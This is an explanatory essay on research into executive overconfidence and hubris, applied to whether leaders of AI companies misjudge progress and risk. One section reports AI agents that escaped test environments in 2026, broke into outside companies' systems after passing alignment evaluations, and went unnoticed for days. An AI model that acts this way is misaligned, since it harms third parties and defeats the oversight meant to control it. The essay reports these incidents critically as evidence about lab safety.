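Companies often pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares now trade at $167, the options are 67% "in the money." A chief executive can't sell these options, and his salary and reputation already depend on the company. A cautious person would use the options fairly early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate therefore took holding the options for too long as a sign that a chief executive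 overestimated how well the company would do under his leadership.

They used three versions of this idea:

- He at least twice kept options that were more than 67% in the money after the fifth year.
- He kept options until the last year before they expired.
- He bought more of the company's stock than he sold in most of his first five years in the data.

The first test classified 58 of 113 chief executives as overconfident, the second 85 of 661, and the third 97 of 158. The tests covered different groups partly because they needed different data, but the shares vary too widely, from 13% to 61%, to show how common overconfidence is. The tests are more useful for comparing chief executives with each other.

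Malmendier and Tate were looking for overestimation of future returns, which is a different error from the overprecision measured in the finance chiefs' survey. Overprecision could even have the opposite effect and make options seem less valuable, because an option is worth more when the stock price might swing widely, and an overprecise person expects small swings.

In their model, a chief executive should keep investing until the last dollar brings back just one dollar. If he overestimates returns by 25%, and the company has enough cash or can borrow cheaply, he will continue until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents, because he expects it to bring back a dollar. If the company would have to sell new shares to invest, he holds back, because he thinks investors are offering too little for them.

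The data fit this prediction. In the main test, an extra dollar of cash flow raised investment by about 23 cents more under an overconfident chief executive than under others. The difference was largest at companies that depended most on selling shares to raise money.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate found that chief executives who were overconfident by the second test had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. Investors also liked these deals less. In the three days around an announcement, the buyer's stock returned an average of 0.90% less than expected, compared with 0.12% less for other chief executives' deals. The economist Richard Roll had proposed in 1986 that hubris explains many takeovers.

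### Other reasons to keep stock options

A chief executive might keep options for reasons that have nothing to do with overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate tested several of them:

| Other reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He knows something good about the company that investors don't | Those who held on beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time |
| He doesn't mind risk | This should make him more willing to borrow, so investment should depend less on cash, not more |
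| He wants to delay paying tax | This explains neither buying extra stock nor the pattern of investment |
| He never gets around to it | More than 68% of those who held until the final year had made other trades in their company's stock or options in the two years before it |

The first alternative is the most serious, so they looked separately at chief executives who had lost money on at least one of the options they held too long. These executives presumably had no valuable inside information, yet their companies' investment was just as sensitive to cash.

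*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) raised two further reasons why executives might keep their options. Boards may forbid executives to exercise them, and executives can sometimes protect themselves against a fall in the stock without selling. The paper then tested the measure against personality assessments. A consulting firm had interviewed candidates for top jobs for about four hours each, and 67 of them later ran public companies. Nine of the 67 kept options until the final year.

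Those nine had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability, which mostly matches psychologists' findings about overconfident people. But they also scored lower on staying calm under pressure and moving fast, where Kaplan and colleagues expected overconfident people to do well. The measure may partly identify weaker chief executives. The link between keeping stock options and making investments that depend on available cash remained when the researchers accounted for ability, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

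Overestimation seems the best single explanation for the pattern, especially since so many of these chief executives lost money by waiting. But keeping options is weak evidence of overestimation in any one person, who may have been following a board rule or a tax adviser's advice.

### Why overconfident managers may reach the top

Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), offered a reason to expect overconfidence among chief executives even if junior managers are no more overconfident than other people. In their model, managers compete to become chief executive, and the board judges them by their results because it can't observe their ability directly. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they choose riskier projects, and their results are more often extremely good or extremely bad. The job goes to someone with extremely good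 results, who is therefore more likely to be overconfident than the average candidate.

Suppose ten equally able managers each run a project, and the board makes whoever does best chief executive. Nine choose projects with the same amount of risk. The tenth underestimates risk and chooses a project whose results have twice the standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed with the same average, he comes first about 24% of the time, instead of 10%. He is just as likely to come last, but then somebody else gets the job. The board's choice is reasonable because good results are normally evidence of ability, but it can't see how much luck each manager needed.

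Goel and Thakor also argued that some overconfidence in a chief executive can benefit shareholders. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a chief executive has only one career and may reject good projects because they are risky. Moderate overconfidence offsets this caution. A chief executive who is too overconfident accepts bad projects and spends too little on evaluating them, and in the model the board fires him.

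This is a theory, and testing it would require measuring managers' calibration before their promotions and following them for years. It also doesn't directly describe founders, who never competed for promotion in their own companies. There could still be a similar selection effect among start-ups, because people mostly hear from founders who took big risks and succeeded.

### Overconfidence and innovation

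The best evidence that overconfidence can help a company comes from research on innovation. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that American companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and spent more on research between 1993 and 2003. These companies also obtained more patents and patent citations for the same research spending. According to the 2010 version of the paper, the advantage appeared only in innovative industries, and overconfidence was not associated with lower sales, profitability or market value relative to assets.

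In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe studied 290 companies and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994. They found that after an overconfident chief executive arrived, a company's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, rose by 25% to 35%. The effect was larger in more competitive industries. Bereskin and Hsu also found, in *New Dogs New Tricks* (2011), that overconfidence was associated with more and better innovation.

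One explanation is that most attempts at something new fail, so a realistic manager who worries about his career will attempt too few. An overconfident manager goes ahead because he thinks he will succeed.

However, these results rely heavily on stock options to identify overconfidence, so they share that measure's problems. A chief executive who knows that his laboratories are close to a breakthrough has a good reason to keep his options, and the patents will follow whether or not he is overconfident. A company that wants to change direction may also choose a bold leader to do so. The nine executives in Kaplan and colleagues' sample who kept their options scored lower on creativity, although a chief executive can fund inventions without being inventive himself.

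The link between overconfidence and innovation is probably real, since it appears in different periods and when overconfident leaders join existing companies. It is much less certain how much of the innovation is due to overconfidence.

### When outsiders bear the losses

The case for overconfident leaders depends on who bears the losses when they are wrong. Usually it is shareholders, who chose to invest, can spread their risk, and can't lose more than they put in. If an overconfident chief executive wastes money on a failed drug, the company can stop and try something else.

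Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. On average it earns $40 million, so shareholders should want it. A chief executive who is afraid of being fired might turn it down, while an overconfident one who puts the chance of success at 80% would accept it, making the right decision because of a mistaken belief.

Now suppose the project also has a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of damage to people outside the company. The expected damage is $100 million, so the project as a whole loses $60 million on average. If the overconfident chief executive puts the chance of damage at 1%, he will expect a net gain of $50 million, even if he cares about outsiders as much as he does about shareholders. His overconfidence no longer corrects for excessive caution, because it makes him underestimate the risk to outsiders, which is the main reason to be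 cautious.

Making an overconfident chief executive own more stock wouldn't solve this, because he already believes he is making the right decision. Malmendier and Tate make the same point about ordinary investments and recommend more active boards instead. There is some evidence that outside rules can help. Suman Banerjee and colleagues found that overconfident chief executives became more restrained after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American corporate governance law.

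Overprecision is more dangerous when the harm can't be undone. It is often worth waiting for more information before making a permanent decision, but an overprecise person thinks there is little left to learn and so sees less reason to wait. He also can't learn from a permanent catastrophe in time to avoid it. Most of the finance chiefs didn't widen their ranges nearly enough, even with repeated chances to correct them.

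Outsiders can gain from overconfidence too. When a company's invention helps its competitors or saves patients' lives, the company receives only part of the benefit, so even a well-calibrated leader may take fewer risks than would be best for society. The argument for overconfidence is therefore strongest when many people outside the company share the gains and only the company bears the losses.

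Releasing a powerful AI model could both benefit and harm many people. The research on innovation counted patents and profits, not harm to outsiders, so it can't show whether the benefits would outweigh the harm. It therefore gives little support to the idea that overconfidence is useful when a decision could cause a catastrophe, even if overconfidence helped the company develop the model.

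## Hubris and the effects of power

Hubris involves power, past success and contempt for advice as well as overconfidence, so the finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market were overconfident but not necessarily hubristic. Researchers have looked for hubris in corporate takeovers, in the careers of politicians, and in experiments that make people feel powerful for a few minutes. The takeover research links signs of hubris to higher prices and larger losses. The experiments suggest that feeling powerful makes people somewhat more confident and less willing to take advice, but they can't measure the effects of holding real power for years.

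### How hubris differs from overconfidence and narcissism

Management researchers use "hubris" for a range of ideas, according to *The dark and bright sides of hubris*. In *The Origin of Failure* (2017), for example, managerial hubris is overconfidence mixed with excessive pride, which people without power can also have. David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, uses "hubris syndrome" for an extreme form of hubris. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011), he said that the syndrome is inseparable from holding and using power, and tends to fade when the power is lost.

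| | Overconfidence | Narcissism | Hubris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | An error of judgment | A personality trait, with grandiosity and a need for admiration | Overconfidence with contempt for advice |
| When it starts | At any time | Usually by early adulthood | After gaining power or great success |
| Does it need power? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens when power is lost | Nothing in particular | It usually persists | It may fade |

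Narcissism is hard to tell apart from hubris because narcissists are often overconfident too. In *Narcissism, Confidence, and Risk Attitude*, Campbell, Goodie and Foster (2004) found that narcissists were more confident in their answers than other people but no more accurate. When they could bet on their answers, they lost more points, partly because they were overconfident and partly because they were more willing to bet.

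Some narcissists also become chief executives. *The Line between Confidence and Hubris*, in strategy+business, describes a 2007 study of 111 chief executives in the computer industry by Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick. Those with narcissistic traits made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results fluctuated more. A chief executive who ignores everyone may therefore have done so long before he gained power, so calling it hubris requires knowing what he was like then.

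### Why overconfident bidders pay too much

Richard Roll proposed in 1986 that hubris could lead companies to overpay for takeovers even if the average bidder is not too optimistic. A company considering a takeover first estimates what the target is worth. If the estimate is below the current market price, the company drops the idea and nobody hears about it. If it is above, the company may bid. The bids that people see therefore come disproportionately from companies whose estimates were too high.

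Suppose a company is worth exactly its market price of $100 million. Ten potential buyers estimate its value independently, and their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $20 million. If the buyer with the highest estimate pays that amount, the price will average about $131 million. The extra $31 million comes entirely from estimation error, and the buyer's shareholders lose it to the seller's.

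A sensible bidder who values a company above its market price would ask why the whole market has missed that value, and would lower her estimate. In Roll's account, a bidder with hubris keeps her estimate because she trusts it over the market's. She also has little chance to learn from experience that she is wrong, since few executives make many large acquisitions.

Overpayment isn't enough to prove hubris, because a chief executive might knowingly overpay to run a larger company. In 1997 Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick therefore tested whether signs of hubris predicted the premium, which is the amount paid above the market price. They studied 106 large acquisitions and used three signs:

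- how well the buyer's company had performed recently
- how much the press had recently praised its chief executive
- how much the chief executive earned compared with the company's other top executives, as a measure of self-importance

Each sign of hubris was strongly associated with higher premiums, as was a combined score. According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, the premium rose with every highly favorable article about the chief executive. The association was stronger when the board included many of the company's own managers, and when the chief executive also chaired it. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when the signs of hubris and the premium were greater.

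All three signs could also mean that a chief executive is good at the job. A successful company has more money to spend, and its board has some reason to trust the person who earned it. The shareholders' losses make that explanation less convincing, since a skilled buyer should have paid high premiums only for companies that were worth them. Investors' dislike of the acquisitions that Malmendier and Tate studied also weakens it. But none of these measures shows whether the chief executive ignored warnings. The research supports a link between success, praise and overpayment more firmly than it supports hubris as the cause of that link.

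### The proposed "hubris syndrome"

In 2009 Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that hubris can amount to an acquired personality disorder. Owen told The Psychologist that it affects people in power who have no mental illness and previously had "normal" personalities. He and Davidson listed 14 signs. Nine overlap with existing personality disorders, mostly the narcissistic one. They considered the other five unique to the syndrome:

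- identifying with the nation or organization so completely that its interests and one's own seem identical
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
- an unshakable belief that a higher court, such as history or God, will vindicate one
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- letting a broad moral vision replace any concern for practicality, cost or results

A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three of the 14 signs, including at least one of these five. Two leaders could both qualify without sharing a sign. The bar is also low. If an observer has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing each sign in an ordinary leader, and these errors are independent, about 13% of ordinary leaders will qualify.

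Selten (2023) argues in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* that psychiatrists should take the syndrome seriously, but he acknowledges that they have been able to test little about it. Hubristic leaders are very unlikely to sit for interviews, so researchers can't do the usual check of whether several clinicians who see the same patient agree on the diagnosis. Observers have to rely instead on speeches, memoirs and accounts from the leaders' enemies.

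Another problem is that these cases were chosen after the fact. Selten's examples include Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Mao's Great Leap Forward, and *The Origin of Failure* mentions Enron and WorldCom. Once a disaster has happened, the leader's earlier confidence looks like a symptom of hubris. Leaders who were just as confident and succeeded seldom make these lists, so the lists can't show how often such confidence ends badly.

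Some evidence comes from word counts rather than impressions. Selten cites research which found that hubristic leaders used "we," "us" and "our" more often in their speech, relative to "I," "me" and "my," than other leaders did. But the researchers had to decide who was hubristic before comparing the two groups, so the finding supports one item on the list more than the diagnosis itself.

Even the claim that hubris fades when people lose power is uncertain. Selten knew of no study that had systematically followed people with hubris syndrome, and he thought the anecdotes suggested that a lack of self-criticism often persists. He proposed following successful young politicians and business people over time. Researchers would then choose their subjects before knowing how their careers turned out, which would avoid hindsight bias and the selection of people who failed.

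For now, "hubris syndrome" is best treated as a description of how some leaders behave. Owen proposed it as a new medical syndrome forty years after he left clinical medicine, as he acknowledged.

### Experiments on power and confidence

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers can randomly assign who feels powerful, usually with a short writing task. Some participants describe a time they had power over someone, and others describe a time someone had power over them. A control group may write about something neutral, such as recent meals.

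In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues used this task in three experiments, measured people's power at work in a fourth, and assigned people to high- or low-power roles in a fifth. *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), a university press release, describes participants betting money on how well they had answered six factual questions. Those who felt powerful lost money, while the others broke even or made money.

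Fast calls this overprecision. A bet on one's own score seems closer to overestimation, as Moore and Healy define it, so the experiments don't directly show that power would narrow a leader's forecast ranges.

The effect also depended on feeling powerful, not just on having a powerful role. In the fifth experiment, some participants took a fake leadership test and were told that they "may not be as competent as others." Those in powerful roles who were told this did not lose more money.

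### Experiments on power and advice

Overconfidence does more damage if it also stops people from listening. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, measured how far people moved toward an adviser's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a jar holds $10 in coins, hears an adviser say $20, and settles on $12, the weight on the advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. When people can't tell whether they or the adviser know more, averaging the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, usually works well.

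In an online experiment with 254 adults, See and colleagues asked participants to estimate the value of coins in three jars. The groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, but the results then differed:

| Group | Confidence in first estimates (1 to 7) | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 4.32 | 0.19 |
| Control | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| Low power | 3.90 | 0.28 |

The high-power group differed significantly from both other groups, which suggests that power reduced advice-taking, not that powerlessness increased it. But the effect was modest. Power lowered the weight on advice by 0.07 compared with the control group, which was already 0.24 below simple averaging, so most of the failure to use advice had nothing to do with power.

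The advisers in that experiment were always right, so anyone who ignored them was bound to do worse. See and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 126 students estimated tuition at seven universities and received real estimates from earlier participants. The powerful students again took less advice, giving it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the low-power students. Their final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power students, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). The result was stronger when each group was compared with how it would have done by always averaging its own estimates with the advice. The powerful students' errors were $1,542 larger than they would have been with averaging, compared with $498 for the low-power students.

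Both groups also became more confident after seeing the advice, although neither used much of it. A leader who has consulted widely may likewise feel more confident in a decision that the consultation barely changed.

See and colleagues tested whether the pattern held at work by surveying 208 people about to start business school and asking their coworkers how open they were to advice. People who reported more power took less advice, according to their coworkers, but the simple correlation was only −0.09 and became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for other factors, including whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. Coworkers rated people who took advice as much better leaders, so people in power don't seem to need to appear certain.

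*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported far larger effects from a similar writing task. In the first experiment, powerful participants completely ignored advice in 66% of their judgments, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% in the low-power group. In the third experiment, when advisers were described as among the top 5% of performers, powerful participants ignored them 56% of the time and low-power participants 7% of the time. Tost and colleagues concluded that powerful people see an expert as a competitor.

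These results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in May 2025. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that a university investigation had concluded that she manipulated data in at least four of her studies. Gino denies misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators reported who had handled the data for their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in this paper. The site doesn't verify these reports, and her involvement isn't evidence that anyone altered this paper's data.

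### How far the experiments have been replicated

Leaving Tost and colleagues aside, two separate teams each found, using more than one method, that power increases confidence. See and colleagues also found in all four of their studies that people with more power took less advice. These are conceptual replications, which test the same idea in different ways. They are weaker evidence than an independent team repeating the same experiment with a plan published in advance, but such repeats were still rare in psychology when these papers appeared.

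*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, raises two broader problems. In many experiments, participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. For example, someone who has just written about being in charge might then act the way they think a powerful person would. Field studies avoid this problem, but they can't easily separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it.

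Feeling powerful therefore probably makes people a little more confident and a little less open to advice. No one knows whether the effect builds up over a decade of running a company. It might be much stronger than in the laboratory, or experience and skeptical colleagues might wear it away.

### What would count as hubris in a founder

A founder who made a bold bet and lost has not thereby shown hubris. Suppose a fifth of founders are hubristic, and their big bets fail 60% of the time, compared with 40% for other founders. After one failed bet, the chance that a founder is hubristic rises only from 20% to 27%. How he made the decision is better evidence:

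| Question | Suggests hubris | Suggests conviction that turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How did he treat advice? | Dismissed it, whoever gave it | Gave more weight to advisers with better records |
| What happened to his critics? | They lost access or their jobs | They stayed and kept arguing |
| How sure was he? | Surer as he gained power, but no more accurate | About as sure as his record justified |
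| What did he do afterward? | Explained the failure away | Changed his mind or his methods |

The third question matters most for telling hubris from a lifelong trait, but it is hard to answer for founders, who were in charge from the start. The best available comparison may be between the years when the company was small and the years after it became rich and famous.

A company could measure some of this with See and colleagues' formula. Suppose a founder puts the chance of a serious safety failure at 5%, hears 25% from the head of the safety team, and settles on 6%. The weight on that advice is 0.05, because the founder moved 1 point of the 20 that separated the two estimates. One such case proves nothing, because the founder may know something the adviser doesn't. But if this happens fifty times, and the founder's final forecasts have worse Brier scores than a simple average of his initial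 estimates and the adviser's would have had, he is giving the advice too little weight.

Some items on Owen and Davidson's list would be poor evidence of hubris in AI founders. Founders say "we" because they are talking about a company, and investors expect them to identify with it. A sweeping moral vision is almost a job requirement at a lab that says it wants to make AI safe for humanity. It becomes a warning sign when the founder uses it to dismiss questions about cost or risk.

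Outsiders can at least avoid diagnosing people they have never met. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a tool that compares politicians by observable patterns, such as how they respond to criticism, instead of labels such as "narcissist." The tool must give a sourced example of each pattern and mention any evidence against it. Its instructions include a warning that a lack of counter-evidence may only mean that nobody recorded it. This applies strongly to AI companies, where there would be no public trace of a founder giving way to his safety team in a private meeting.

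There is no known systematic study of hubris among AI founders. A good one would need records from before and after their companies became powerful, showing what advisers told the founders, what the founders decided and how sure they were.

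## Whether the leaders of AI companies are overconfident

Nobody has measured how well calibrated the leaders of frontier labs are, because there is no public set of their probability judgments to score. People who call them overconfident usually rely on one or more of three premises:

1. The leaders expect AI to advance faster than it does.
2. They overrate their ability to keep it under control.
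3. Competition favors optimists, because the company that sees the least danger goes ahead first.

The first premise is weak. Some leaders have predicted too much too soon, but independent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. The second premise has some support from AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026, although outsiders don't know how likely the companies had thought such escapes were. The third follows arithmetically from assumptions that only partly hold for AI companies.

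### How well outsiders predicted AI progress

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related technical trends. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. By 2025, the organizers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

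| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But all four results came from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

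The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted what would happen in 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

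Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and the forecasts were furthest off on weapons.

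Mathematics has produced the biggest surprise so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a question about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, with the help of the company's Claude models. The community that maintains Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, said it had "full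 confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

A forecast of 10% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81. One such miss doesn't prove that the experts were miscalibrated, but the same panel has also underestimated AI progress on other questions. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only 5 of 15 problems.

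In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

People inside the companies can be surprised too. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis as "an unreasonable challenge." Claude failed that time, and Alpöge had his proof about three months later. Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected success by the end of the year, though the phrase isn't a forecast.

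Forecasting slow progress can make people overconfident about safety, even though it may sound cautious. A lab that takes light precautions because it is 95% sure that its next model can't help anyone make a biological weapon will be underprepared if progress is faster than it expects. Most forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed made a milder version of this mistake.

### Predictions by lab leaders

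Murphy and colleagues noted that prominent lab leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than most of the panel did. Most of that period is still to come. Some earlier predictions can already be checked:

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 | It didn't arrive by 2018; the second date is still to come |
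| Dario Amodei, July 2023 | A substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | Partly right: models can now give non-experts meaningful help |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
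| Sam Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, likely in 2026 | Right |

Amodei said in October 2025 that his prediction about code had come true inside Anthropic, but his original prediction wasn't limited to Anthropic. He seems to have been right that AI would write more of the code, but wrong about how quickly. By October 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, according to New York City Council testimony by Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

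Five well-known predictions are not a fair sample, and only Legg's came with probabilities. His 10% for 2018 earns a Brier score of 0.01, but anyone else who gave 10% would get the same score. Words such as "probably" and "likely" leave room for argument about what the speaker meant. Some predictions can't be scored at all, such as Altman's that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon."

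Overall, the leaders erred by expecting too much too soon, while the outsiders usually expected too little. The average of the two groups' forecasts would probably have been more accurate than either. This is weak evidence that the leaders were overconfident about progress, at least compared with the people who doubted them.

Even an excellent record of predicting AI progress wouldn't show that a leader judges danger well. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Altman's successful 2026 prediction and Musk's missed prediction are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI and xAI can control what they build.

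### When test environments failed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December.

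Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, testified about the Hugging Face breach at the New York hearing. He said the agents had received "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations," which test whether a model sticks to its intended goals, and that OpenAI took days to discover what had happened. Kokotajlo is a longtime critic of the labs, but if he is right, OpenAI trusted both its tests before the run and its monitoring during the run more than it should have.

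Whether this was overconfidence depends on what OpenAI had expected. Suppose a company runs 50 large agent tests in a year, and the tests are independent:

| Chance of a breach the company assigned to each test | Chance of at least one breach in 50 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

One breach would give a company little reason to change its mind if it had estimated a 1% chance of a breach in each test, but a company that had estimated 0.01% should suspect that it was badly wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published such an estimate before the incidents, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

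The breach also doesn't show whether OpenAI failed to see the risk or knowingly imposed it on Hugging Face.

Other hints suggest that the companies judge their own safety too favorably. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Kokotajlo argued that AI developers are unusually likely to think they have solved a safety problem when they have only covered it up, because they train their systems instead of designing them line by line. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

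The publicly known failures aren't a fair sample either. Tests in which nothing goes wrong seldom make the news, and a company that investigates carefully and publishes its findings may look worse than one that doesn't. Still, safeguards usually need to work nearly every time, so a few serious failures can be enough to show that they were too weak, even if the failures can't show how confident anyone was in them.

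Gioino reported that at the same hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how large the risk of losing control was. That may be an honest answer, but a company that can't estimate a risk also can't know that it is small enough to accept, which makes going ahead harder to defend.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five companies could each build a system that would do more harm than good. If each decides independently, the system will be built if even one company misjudges it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and describes it for any group in which one member can act for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy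 large areas of farmland.

In their model, every company cares only about the common good, and none is biased. Let the true value of building the system be −1, and let each company's estimate equal that value plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, so it goes ahead by mistake when its error is above 1. That happens 15.9% of the time. With *N* companies and independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

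1 − (1 − 0.159)^*N*.

The chance that at least one company makes a large mistake in judging the system is 16% with one company, 29% with two, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The chance rises only because more companies could make the mistake, since each company's judgment is as good as before.

On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 above the truth. The most optimistic company therefore thinks the system is worth about +0.16, when it is really worth −1. Roll's explanation of why companies overpay for takeovers works the same way.

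A company that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding a higher estimate before it acts. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, where systems are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold rises from 0 for a single company to 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The companies could also decide together. For five companies and a system worth −1, different rules give very different results:

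| Rule | Chance that someone builds the system |
|---|---|
| Each company builds it if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% |
| Each company builds it only if its own estimate is above 1 | 11% |
| One company, chosen in advance, decides for all five | 16% |
| A majority of the five must estimate a value above 0 | 3% |

### When companies make the same mistakes

AI companies' errors probably aren't independent. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and move from one company to another. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

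If the correlation between any two companies' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. If the correlation is 1, all five make the same error and the chance is 16%, the same as for one company. The curse disappears because no company is more optimistic than the others.

When the correlation between the companies' errors is 1, however, the five either all refuse or all go ahead, so there is never a dissenter to warn the others. A majority vote also stops helping, because the votes after the first add no information.

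A shared bias increases the risk further. Suppose every company overrates the system by 0.5 on top of its random error. One company alone would then go ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of five with independent errors would do so 84% of the time. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) pointed out that such optimism increases the risk but is separate from the curse. Because the curse can lead a group of unbiased companies to a bad decision, it isn't evidence that any company's leaders are biased.

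Selection can also happen inside a company. Suppose ten senior people put the chance of disaster at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, for an average of 27.5%. If the three most worried people resign, the average among the other seven is 20%, although nobody has learned anything new. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and told the New York council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, left Google DeepMind in June over a military contract. People who consider the work too dangerous are presumably less likely to join or stay, but two resignations don't show how much views have shifted at either company.

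### Does the curse apply to AI companies?

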